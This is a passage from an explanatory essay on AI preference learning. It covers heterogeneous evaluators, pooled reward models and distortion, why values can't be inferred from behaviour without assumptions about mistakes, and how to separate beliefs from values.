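- very large weights are not too common.

Another solution is to keep asking pairwise questions but record which answers came from the same person. Everyone in the divided population who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, compared with only a third of those who prefer A to B in the mixed population. Two linked answers per person are therefore enough to tell these populations apart.

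Identifying one person's weights takes many more comparisons. Chidambaram and colleagues show that it requires at least as many different comparisons as there are features, and a language model could have an enormous number of features. Their formula also uses the probability of each choice, which a single answer does not reveal.

Finding groups of similar people is easier. Chidambaram and colleagues developed a method that alternates between estimating each person's group and training a language model for each group. They tested it on simulated people from four countries, with 32 linked answers per person based on opinion polls. The resulting models predicted preferences with 71–77% accuracy, about the same as models trained with country labels. But a single model trained on the pooled answers reached 68–75%, so this test could show only a small advantage for the method.

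A harder test used simulated personalities, including two exact opposites, with only one answer per person. Three-way choices gave 58% accuracy for each of the two opposed groups, compared with 52% and 55% for pairwise choices. Models trained with the true group labels reached 76% and 77%, so three-way choices left most of the gap open.

The better approach depends on what the developer can collect and wants to learn. Three-way choices work with anonymous data, but evaluators have to compare three outputs at once. Linked answers require a persistent identifier, which can be a random code, and preferences that stay stable between questions. They can show whether people who like brief code also like brief medical advice. Three-way choices about one prompt at a time can show this only if we assume that the same weights apply to both subjects. Personalisation needs linked answers or some other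 information about the user, because knowing that half of all users prefer A doesn't show whether a particular user does.

### What a pooled reward model learns

Developers often ignore differences between evaluators and fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the model. This includes who the evaluator was, what instructions they followed, and the day of the week.

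They prove that if the developer compares every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited pooled data ranks outputs by their average chance of beating the others, just as the Borda count described earlier does. This happens because training adjusts the scores until each output's average predicted win rate matches its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

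A high win rate doesn't guarantee a high average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose mentioning the grants lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of users, because it wastes their time, and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 1.2 points, but 80% of users prefer answers that don't mention the grants, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

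If hidden context adds random noise to each option's utility, drawn independently from the same distribution, the fitted ranking generally matches the ranking by average utility. In the grant example, income affects one option far more than the other, so this condition fails. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons.

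Pooling can also favour outputs that nobody likes very much. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of user, who choose between summaries by the Bradley–Terry model:

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
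| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest win rate. Type 1 users prefer the long summary to the medium one by 3 points and choose it 95% of the time. The other two types prefer the medium one by only 1 point but choose it 73% of the time. A preference that is three times as strong therefore has much less than three times the effect on the win rate.

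The result also depends on which pairs the developer compares, as in the cycles that Pukdee and colleagues studied. Shirali and colleagues estimated group preferences from 1,519 survey questions by the Pew Research Center. For 306 of them, the pooled ranking could change if some options appeared in comparisons more often than others, and for 136 of those, the top option changed.

People who know how the developer will use their answers may also have a reason to misreport their preferences. Under the Borda count, someone who wants X to win can help it by voting against its closest rival, even when they think the alternative is worse. A developer who treats such answers as sincere is using the wrong behaviour model.

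### How much average utility pooling can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the potential loss by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method learns. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users could have been twice as well off on average.

They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities. A number β, the same for everyone, sets how reliably users choose the better option. With one comparison from each user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

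(β/2) × (1 + *e*^−β) / (1 − *e*^−β)

when there are many options. If the developer is free to choose any policy, the distortion of standard reinforcement learning from human feedback is at most the square of this number:

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for the standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
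| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people become more reliable, because nearly error-free choices reveal little about the strength of a preference.

The proof uses a small group with intense preferences. Suppose β is 5, and 20% of users value option X at 1 and every other option at 0. The remaining 80% value X at 0 and every other option at 0.1. X has an average utility of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but users' choices between any two options split almost exactly 50–50. Adjusting the group sizes slightly makes the split exact. Any method can then identify X only by chance, which is unlikely when there are many options.

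Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of outputs that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons, achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion. The guarantee still holds when the developer keeps the trained model close to the original, as is usual in practice. Under that constraint, the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing pairs it has no limit. These are worst-case results, so they don't measure how much real users lose.

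Asking each user for several comparisons doesn't improve the guarantee for either method, because neither uses how a user's answers relate to each other. A method that did might find X, since people who choose it over one option usually choose it over others too.

### What information about evaluators adds

Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about evaluators, comparisons can't identify even the ranking of outputs by average utility. Suppose one output beats another 67% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average utility gap is 0.71 if every evaluator chooses it with probability 67%, but 1.47 if half choose it 97% of the time and the other half 37%.

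If each evaluator answered the question twice, their two answers would match 56% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second. This assumes the two answers have independent errors, which may be false if evaluators remember what they said. Shirali and colleagues instead use linked answers to different questions to train a model that predicts how often such repeated answers would match. They use these predictions to estimate how much the gap varies between people, then correct direct preference optimisation for that variation. The correction is approximate, but in a small simulation it moved the learned policy towards the one with the highest average utility.

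With a label from every type of user on every pair, a developer can learn the best policy for the average user exactly, given enough data. One way is to keep only the unanimous verdicts. For example, three types might value the first output over the second by 2, 1 and −1.5. If the types' errors are independent, their odds multiply, so the odds that a unanimous verdict favours the first output are exp(2 + 1 − 1.5), or about 4.5 to 1. Taking the logarithm of these odds and dividing by three gives the average gap, 0.5.

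Using only the pairs on which every type agrees wastes a lot of data. With ten types and evenly balanced choices, all ten would agree on only about one pair in 512. Shirali and colleagues prove that with four or more equally common types, any loss function that trains the policy directly on such labels and reliably finds the best policy must ignore all disagreements. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids this waste but takes more computing and storage.

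The researchers tested the unanimous method with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Reward models trained on pooled labels agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for those trained on unanimous labels. The comparison favors the unanimous method because the researchers kept drawing simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real evaluators.

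Even one comparison per user can be more useful if the developer knows which groups the user belongs to and can give different groups different outputs. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows how to achieve Gölz and colleagues' best possible guarantee for every group at once, even when groups overlap. Each group's benchmark is the best single mix of outputs for that group. If membership reveals nothing about preferences, no method can improve the worst-case guarantee. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite that the model is allowed to give them, distortion approaches 1, which means no loss. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08 with this method, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

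### Detecting and reporting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of utilities for each output instead of a single score. They tested it on data where some evaluators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the outputs explained 89% of the estimated variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The drop correctly indicated that the model's inputs lacked relevant information.

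The estimated ranges also helped on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Another version of the researchers' method did so 13% of the time when it scored each answer by the low end of its range, with only a slight loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

However, these ranges depend on the assumption that hidden context affects each output independently. The method would produce the same ranges for the divided and mixed populations even with unlimited pairwise data from both. A developer can use it to detect disagreement, but not to find out who disagrees or which of their preferences occur together.

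A good fit to pooled data can also hide large errors within each group. *Position*, a 2026 paper on the hidden effects of pooling, simulates two groups with opposite preferences over five attributes. The pooled model gave all five almost no weight. Its mean squared error was only 0.008 for the population as a whole, but 0.06 to 0.07 within each group. In a second simulation, the ratio of within-group error to overall error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the groups became more different. The simulations use groups chosen to disagree, so they don't show how often pooling hides large errors.

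The paper proposes that research on aligning AI with diverse values should disclose:

- the composition of the subgroups;
- the estimated preferences within each subgroup, including the uncertainty;
- the size of the identification gap;
- how much the results depend on the assumed mixture of groups.

In the example with three styles of answer, the last two items would show that pairwise data fit both a divided population and a mixed one, and that the best pair of styles to offer depends on which population the developer assumes. Reporting preferences within groups is harder if the developer never recorded who gave which answer, and the estimates may then reflect the assumed mixture more than the data.

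### How to weigh people

Even if the developer knew everyone's preferences, they would still have to decide what to do about disagreement. Suppose the population is divided, everyone must get the same style, and the styles have these utilities:

| Style | First half | Second half | Average | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
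| C | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

A and C have the highest average, but B is best for whoever does worst. B also has the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far each half falls short of its own favourite.

Comparisons support some of these rules better than others. Adding 5 to all of the first half's utilities wouldn't change anyone's choices, but the lowest utility for each style would become 0 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C. C would then replace B as the best style for whoever does worst. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if a rule combines the types' utilities for each output and such shifts never change its ranking, the rule must be a weighted sum.

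Regret also avoids the problem, because the added 5 cancels when we subtract from the score of each half's favourite. Chidambaram and colleagues use a rule that minimises the largest regret of any group. In their test with four countries, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary pooled training. But regret and weighted sums both require a convention for comparing one person's gains with another's, like the one the company needed for Ana and Ben.

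The developer also has to choose how much weight each person gets. Shirali and colleagues treat the average across users as the natural default, but accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people. Pooling answers sets these weights even if nobody thinks about them. If every answer counts equally, an evaluator who labels 1,000 pairs has 100 times as much influence as one who labels 10, and people who use the system but never label anything have none.

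## Separating what people value from the mistakes they make

A developer who has decided how much weight to give each person still has to decide which of that person's choices to take at face value. Suppose Fay says she is on a diet. She never buys cake, but she eats it whenever a colleague brings some to the office. She may want to lose weight but keep giving in to temptation, or she may want cake and talk about dieting because her friends do. An assistant that orders food for the office should leave cake off the list in the first case and add it in the second.

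The softmax rule can't represent the first case. It treats mistakes as random and makes them rarer as the stakes rise, so under this rule someone who eats the cake every time must like cake a great deal. To represent systematic mistakes, we need a more general behaviour model.

### Any values can explain any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skill and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann then suppose that an AI system already knows the person's whole policy. In Fay's case, it knows what she would do in every possible situation, including what she would say if someone asked about her diet.

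Even this doesn't identify her reward function without some restriction on the planner. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy, so Fay's policy is consistent with any values.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that an AI system can't reliably limit the damage by choosing a cautious plan. Whatever plan it follows, there is a reward function under which its regret, or shortfall from the best available plan, is at least half the largest regret possible.

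We can see why by comparing a reward function with its exact opposite. Suppose Fay likes cake, and the best lunch plan is worth 10 to her and the worst is worth −10. If her values are the opposite, those two values swap. A plan worth 4 in the first case is worth −4 in the second, so its regret, or how far it falls short of the best plan, is 6 in the first case and 14 in the second. The two regrets add up to 20 for any plan, so at least one of them is 10 or more. This is a worst-case result, and it applies only while nothing rules out either reward function.

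### Why simpler explanations don't solve the problem

A planner that ignores what Fay wants seems contrived, so it is natural to look for the simplest explanation of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They compare the explanation most people would accept with three degenerate ones and one that reverses its sign:

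| Explanation | What Fay values | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Losing weight, with some pleasure from cake | Plans sensibly, but gives in when cake is in front of her |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows her policy whatever she values |
| Greedy | Doing exactly what she does at each moment | Takes the most rewarding action available now |
| Anti-greedy | Avoiding exactly what she does at each moment | Takes the least rewarding action available now |
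| Sign-flipped | The opposite of the first row | Plans as the first Fay would if her values were reversed |

All five explanations predict the same behaviour, including the remarks about dieting, but what an assistant should do depends heavily on which one is correct. If Fay is greedy, she is already doing everything right. If she is anti-greedy, everything she does is a mistake. If the sign-flipped explanation is correct, the assistant should put much more cake in the office.

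The argument that simplicity favours the degenerate explanations starts from the fact that no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy, since running the explanation's planner on its reward function produces that policy. The three degenerate explanations come close to this lower limit because each needs only a few lines of code beyond the policy's own program. For the greedy one, those lines give a reward of 1 to any action the policy would take and 0 to all others. A few extra lines also turn the intended explanation into the sign-flipped one.

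"A few extra lines" depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the intended explanation and every other explanation takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which these conversions add no more than some small number of characters. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language. The steps of the argument therefore have different standing:

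| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function can explain any behaviour | Theorem |
| Any plan risks at least half the largest possible regret | Theorem |
| The three degenerate explanations are among the simplest that fit | Theorem for reasonable languages |
| The sign-flipped explanation is about as simple as the intended one | Theorem for reasonable languages |
| The intended explanation is not among the simplest | Conjecture |

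Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by pointing out how much detail an accurate account of human bias would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of someone's behaviour would need to include the size of every such effect. It would also need to include a judgment about what is rational where people disagree, as they do across cultures and sometimes within one conversation.

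This shows that the intended explanation is complicated, but not that a simpler one exists. Fay's behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that generates it might describe her goals and her weaknesses. In that case the degenerate explanations would be slightly longer than the intended one. The sign-flipped explanation is harder to dismiss, because a program that picks the highest number from a list is about as long as one that picks the lowest number from the same list with its signs reversed. So we can't use simplicity to tell whether high numbers stand for what Fay wants or for what she wants to avoid.

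Reviewers for NeurIPS 2018, a machine-learning conference, criticised an earlier draft on other grounds. One wrote that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret result, and asked for a better defence of the claim that the intended explanation is complicated. That reviewer later found the reply convincing. Another objected that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without experiments on people.

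Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the three degenerate explanations remain among the simplest even if the measure also counts running time. For two of them, the proof needs an extra assumption about what planners can take as input. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complicated would exclude all three, but not a mixture in which Fay is indifferent at work and greedy at home.

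The five explanations all predict the same behavior from Fay, so the differences between them matter only when the system is supposed to do better than she does. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes this point in a post about a deliberately easy version of the problem, in which the system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, a perfectly accurate model of the person only lets the system imitate them. To do better, it needs a model of the person's mistakes, which accuracy alone can't provide.

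### Why watching people in more situations isn't enough

Demonstrations from two different environments can identify a reward function up to a constant if the behaviour model is known. In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the planner is unknown and the policy already covers every situation, so there is no further environment in which to observe Fay.

This conflicts with everyday experience, since we often work out what people want by seeing more of what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. Her call fits two explanations. She may want money and expect to win because few hands could beat hers, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is even better.

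The blog post *Figuring out what Alice wants* argues that we need prior assumptions about people to tell whether Alice wants to win money or to lose to Bob. If she glimpsed Bob's cards, saw that they were weak and still called, most people would conclude that she wanted the money. But an agent that wanted to lose to Bob could act in every situation exactly as one that wanted money would. We ignore this possibility because no human we know works that way, which is an assumption about the planner.

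Looking inside Alice's head could provide evidence about her desires beyond what her behaviour provides. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two short programs that both call in this hand. One estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who read the code would attribute different desires to the two programs. But the reader would have to trust that a variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance, and brains have no labelled variables.

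An assumption about which choices count as errors can settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, because it concerns what people ought to do given their values and can't be derived from observation alone. For Fay, we might assume that the choices she makes a day ahead reflect her values better than the ones she makes with cake in sight. Her refusal to buy cake is then evidence about what she values, and her eating it is evidence about her weaknesses. Even a complete record of her choices couldn't test the assumption, since both of the original stories about Fay predict the same record.

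The weak assumption that Fay has goals and sometimes fails to achieve them may not be enough, because it excludes the three degenerate explanations but not mixtures of them. *Figuring out what Alice wants* proposes extracting the assumptions people already use to interpret each other, since people tend to agree about matters such as whether drink impairs judgement. A commenter objected that people's methods of interpreting each other are no easier to identify than their values. The post's author agreed but thought both problems could be solved, partly by studying how brains represent situations as better or worse.

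### What a single assumption about errors can achieve

Sometimes a modest assumption is enough for a useful answer. Suppose a developer shows evaluators two answers, A and B, with one labelled as the standard choice, and wants to know what share of evaluators prefer A. When A has the label, 70% choose A, compared with 40% when B has it. The method that Goldin and Reck applied to opt-in and opt-out policies also works here, with the label in place of the default. They call its four assumptions *frame separability* (the label doesn't change what people prefer), *frame exogeneity* (which answer people see labelled is unrelated to how they would choose), the *consistency principle* (anyone who would choose the same answer whichever one is labelled prefers that answer) and *frame monotonicity* (labelling an answer never makes anyone switch away from it).

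As with the defaults, people who choose against the label reveal their preferences, and here 40% reveal that they prefer A and 30% that they prefer B. The other 30% follow the label, so their preferences are unknown, and the total share who prefer A is between 40% and 70%.

The conclusion depends heavily on frame monotonicity. If 30% of evaluators always choose against the label, the observed 70% and 40% imply that 60% follow the label, 10% choose A under both labels, and nobody chooses B under both. The share who prefer A could then be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

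More time to decide might narrow the original range. Suppose that with an extra minute, 60% of evaluators choose A when the label favours A, and 45% choose A when it favours B. Then 45% choose A under both labels, 40% choose B under both, and only 15% follow the label, so the range shrinks to between 45% and 60%. The extra minute also made a different 15% of evaluators consistent, and we learn that a third of them prefer A and two-thirds prefer B. This also assumes that extra time doesn't change anyone's preference or make anyone more dependent on the label.

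Goldin and Reck's pension data show how the answer tightens as the assumptions get stronger. An American company switched in 1998 from a pension plan that new employees had to join to one that they had to leave. Enrolment was 49% under the old rule and 86% under the new one. The last three rows each add a different assumption to the basic four:

| Assumptions | Share of employees who prefer to enrol |
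|---|---|
| The first three | 35–100% |
| All four | 49–86% |
| Employees who ignore the default are at least as likely to want to enrol | 49–78% |
| Employees of the same pay, age, sex and race have the same preferences whether or not they follow the default | 75% |
| Employees follow the default when switching would gain them too little, and those gains follow a normal distribution within each group | 69% |

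The two exact figures come from the same data and differ by 6 points because they rest on different assumptions. Both support the conclusion that most employees want to enrol. The range in the second row requires neither assumption and almost supports the same conclusion.

All of these figures depend on the consistency principle, which can fail if people make the same mistake under both conditions. An employee might refuse to enrol under either rule because she gives too much weight to this month's pay. Similarly, Fay would eat the cake whether it was at the front or the back of the table, so moving it would reveal nothing about her diet. The method removes only the errors that the developer exposes by changing the conditions.

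### When choices conflict

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) takes the more cautious approach of defining what is better for a person directly from that person's choices, without trying to infer hidden values. One option is *unambiguously chosen* over another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the label, the default or the time of day. If the person's choices between two options conflict, the criterion does not rank them.

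If the developer could observe every evaluator under both labels, this method would rank A above B for 40% of them, B above A for 30%, and neither answer higher for the remaining 30%. Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a cycle, and that no other method can settle more cases without sometimes overruling a person's choices. But the developer most needs guidance about the people for whom the method gives no ranking.

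Suppose Fay declines cake when asked on Thursday about Friday, then eats it on Friday. Some would trust the earlier choice because she made it calmly, while others would trust the later one because only someone looking at a cake can fully appreciate it. Bernheim and Rangel point out that patterns of choice can't resolve this disagreement. An analyst can get a more decisive result by excluding some choices, but someone has to justify the exclusion.

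*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) argues that many AI systems make such decisions without anyone noticing. It describes an imaginary smart pantry that learns its owner's tastes from what she eats. She can't resist crisps, so she has been buying only small bags. The pantry detects how quickly she finishes them and orders large ones. It predicts what she will eat very accurately, but she ends up eating far more crisps than she wants to.

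Kleinberg and colleagues call this an *inversion problem*, because the developer must infer a mental state from behaviour. They compare it to sonar, where a submarine's crew needs to know the speed of sound in water to turn an echo's return time into a distance. A developer similarly needs a model of behaviour to turn what people do into an estimate of what they value. This model is harder to establish than the speed of sound, which physicists can measure over a known distance, because we seldom know a person's values independently of their behaviour.

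The same problem arises when developers train a system on experts' judgements. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. A system that predicts what radiologists say will learn those errors as well as their expertise. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no such system that corrects for fatigue, and the data typically don't include how long the radiologist had been working. Recording this would take little effort and would let a developer compare fresh and tired judgements of similar X-rays. We would still have to assume that the fresh judgements are better, which few people would dispute.

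The assumption is more controversial for the pantry. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. Adopting that definition means assuming from the start that the owner's small bags express her preferences and her late-night eating does not.

### Learning the mistakes from data

If nobody can list all of people's biases, perhaps a machine can learn them, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that it would need some assumptions to do so. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried two sets of assumptions on simulated people in small grid worlds. In the first version, the learner was given the rewards for some tasks. It used those tasks to train a neural network to imitate the person's planner, then used the network to infer the rewards in other tasks. In the second version, the learner wasn't given the rewards for any task, so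 it started with a planner that was close to optimal and adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

The first version assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both sets of tasks. The second assumes that people are nearly rational. Learning the planner gave better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network was only an approximate planner, and the approximation worsened the results more than the learning improved them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also calls the practical difficulties of this approach significant.

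Later work modelled particular biases by hand. In 2021, Lawrence Chan and colleagues simulated many kinds of irrationality and confirmed that the wrong behaviour model can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that a more accurate model reduces them. They also found that a person whose biases the learner knows can reveal more about a reward function than a perfectly rational person does, because the biased person may make different mistakes under two reward functions that would lead a perfect planner to act the same way.

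A developer can borrow the idea behind Shah and colleagues' first version by giving evaluators some tasks with known goals. For example, the developer could tell evaluators that the only aim is to find the answer with fewer factual errors. If they still pick the longer answer too often, the developer can measure that bias and correct for it in ordinary comparisons. The correction assumes that evaluators accept the stated goal and that length misleads them by the same amount in ordinary comparisons. If people also had good reasons to value longer answers in ordinary use, the correction would remove part of what they want.

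### How much a small error matters

No model of behaviour is exactly right, and good predictions don't show that a model is close enough to infer what people value. In a post on the risks of using the wrong model, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but a few small errors about how the work leads to the goal would make it less accurate than the false model.

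They also simulated a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to finish a task and does it on the last one. A learner that allowed only for random mistakes was very confident after six days that she didn't care about the task. A second learner, which allowed that she might give too much weight to the present, never reached that conclusion.

Skalse and Abate work out in general which errors the standard models can tolerate. In one of their results, the developer uses the version of the softmax rule that calculates future value as if the person will always choose the best action. The person actually makes mistakes in a different pattern, but still chooses the best action more often than any other in every state. Any reward function that fits the data must then make the most common action the best one, so the learned reward leads to the right policy in that environment even if the sizes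 of the rewards are wrong. Fay doesn't meet this condition if she wants to lose weight, because her most common response to cake is to eat it.

For other targets and errors, Skalse and Abate find that very mild errors in the behaviour model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, if someone picks X over Y 50.1% of the time, a model that is wrong by 0.2 percentage points can reverse the inferred preference. The reversal is harmless if the person barely cares which one they get, but not if they care a lot and choose very erratically.

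Errors in the discount factor can grow in a similar way, because they compound over time. Suppose someone is indifferent between avoiding an hour of tedious work today and receiving a benefit in 100 days. The benefit must be worth 2.7 hours of work if their daily discount factor is 0.99, and 7.5 hours if it is 0.98. This choice is consistent with both, so a developer who later has to decide how much work the benefit justifies will get very different answers depending on which factor they assume.

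### Asking a language model

One reply to this is that language models have already learned how people tell goals from lapses, because they were trained on diaries, novels and advice columns in which people explain what they wanted and what they regret. If a developer described Fay to a current model, it would probably answer that she wants to lose weight and struggles with temptation.

This doesn't refute the theorem, because everything people have written is also behaviour, and a degenerate planner can explain it too. The model instead supplies a learned assumption that people are usually right when they describe a choice as a mistake. This assumption is far more detailed than any list of biases researchers could write by hand, and it rules out the sign-flipped explanation. How much to rely on it depends on how accurate the model's judgements are.

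In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model that they trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all of the experiments, it predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than existing psychological models did. But Christiano considers this kind of accuracy insufficient, because a model can predict a choice without identifying whether the choice was a mistake.

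*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu et al., 2025) provides more direct evidence. It compares the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o, with a large set of real choices between gambles. The models expected people to maximise average winnings more often than people do. In a second test, the models inferred what someone wanted from that person's choices, and their inferences correlated strongly with those of human participants. People also tend to overestimate how rational others are, so the models seem to have learned how people interpret each other, including this error.

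These models are old, and newer ones may predict choices better without special training. The second result would still leave a problem, because matching human judgement closely is useful only to the extent that the judgement is accurate. If observers and models both assume that Fay eats cake because she has decided it is worth it, their agreement is not evidence that she decided this.

Human judgements also vary, so a developer has to decide which ones the model should reproduce. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another study in which hearing an argument changed people's minds about which choice was rational. A model's answer about Fay may depend on whose writing it learned from and on how the developer words the question.

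The developer could check a sample of the model's verdicts with the people concerned. For example, the developer could ask Fay which of last month's lunches she regrets and compare her answers with the model's. She might answer differently if asked before lunch on a day with no cake in the office than if asked while eating a slice, so the developer would have to decide when to ask her. Choosing the cake-free day assumes that she judges her own interests best when nothing is tempting her.

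## Separating what people value from what they believe

Fay might also eat the cake because she thinks it contains half as much sugar as it does. Her goals and planning would then be fine, but her belief about the sugar would be wrong. When people choose under uncertainty, their choices depend on both what they believe and what they value, and we often can't tell from the choices alone how much each contributed.

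Suppose Gita and Hal both refuse a drug whose benefit they each rate at 4:

| | Believed chance of a side effect | How bad it would be | Expected harm as they see it | Expected harm if the true chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 10% | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Hal | 50% | 10 | 5 | 2 |

If the true chance is 20%, Gita is right to refuse and Hal should take the drug. Varying the benefit wouldn't tell them apart, because both would switch at a benefit of 5. The economist Jacques Drèze notes a common view that medical decisions should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utilities. To do this, the doctor has to separate the patient's utilities from the patient's own probabilities.

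Demonstrations have the same problem. As Rawat and Rust note, people act on what they believe their actions will do, so an analyst who uses the true transition probabilities assumes that those beliefs are correct. A driver who avoids a bridge because she wrongly expects a toll would then appear to dislike bridges.

### Why bets don't settle the question

Economists traditionally measure beliefs by offering bets. If someone will pay at most $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, she seems to think the chance of rain is 10%. But this inference works only if a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. Economists say a person has *state-dependent utility* when the value she places on a result depends on which state of the world occurs.

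Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. Extra money would be worth more to her if he recovered. In Tsakas's 2023 version, she is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. With the insurance, she is $10,000 worse off if he recovers and $90,000 better off if he doesn't. If she is neutral about risk, her indifference fits any of these beliefs:

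| Value of a dollar if he recovers, compared with if he doesn't | Her belief that he will recover |
|---|---|
| The same | 90% |
| Twice as much | 82% |
| Nine times as much | 50% |

More bets wouldn't help, because expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility in each state. We can replace her probabilities with any others, as long as none is zero, and adjust her utilities to compensate:

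new utility in a state = old utility × (old probability of the state / new probability)

Every bet then has the same expected utility as before, so a complete record of her choices among bets would still fit both versions.

Leonard Savage's 1954 framework, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, avoids this by assuming that a given result has the same utility in every state. Choices can test part of this assumption. For example, if she took more risks with money when her husband was healthy, no state-independent utility would fit her choices. But even if her attitude to risk is the same in both states, a dollar could still be worth twice as much to her in one of them. Tsakas recounts that Savage told the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

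The assumption doesn't affect predictions of her next bet, because all the versions predict the same one, but it does affect conclusions about what she believes. In *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, Grant and Karni (2002) analyse an incentive contract designed using the probabilities and utilities that the standard model attributes to a worker. If those are wrong, the contract can lead the worker to act against the designer's interests.

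A strong preference about the outcome doesn't always distort bets. The woman could be far happier if her husband recovered and still bet according to her beliefs, as long as an extra dollar was worth the same to her either way.

### Changing the probabilities

To separate beliefs from values, we need something that changes how likely people think the outcomes are without changing how much they care about them, just as rainfall changes the supply of a crop without changing the demand for it.

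Drèze gives the example of a sailor crossing the Atlantic who may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or a storm that breaks the mast. Taking on a volunteer crew makes a broken mast less likely if there is a storm, but doesn't affect the chance of a storm. Tomorrow's weather forecast will change how likely the sailor thinks a storm is. His choices about the crew link his utilities in the two storm states, and his plans for responding to the forecast link those to his utilities in calm weather. Together, these choices and plans identify both his probabilities and the relative scales of his utilities.

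In general, the actions and the news must produce at least as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. Drèze also assumes that having a crew doesn't change how much the sailor minds a broken mast, and that the probability of each forecast is known. He accepts that most real situations are unlikely to meet these conditions.

An easier approach is to state the probability in the question. Tsakas describes 1983 work by Edi Karni and colleagues that uses people's hypothetical choices at stated probabilities. A doctor could ask Gita and Hal whether they would take the drug if the chance of the side effect were exactly 20%. Gita would refuse and Hal would accept. This approach assumes that they believe the stated figure while answering and would make the same choice in reality.

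### Evaluators who see only part of the work

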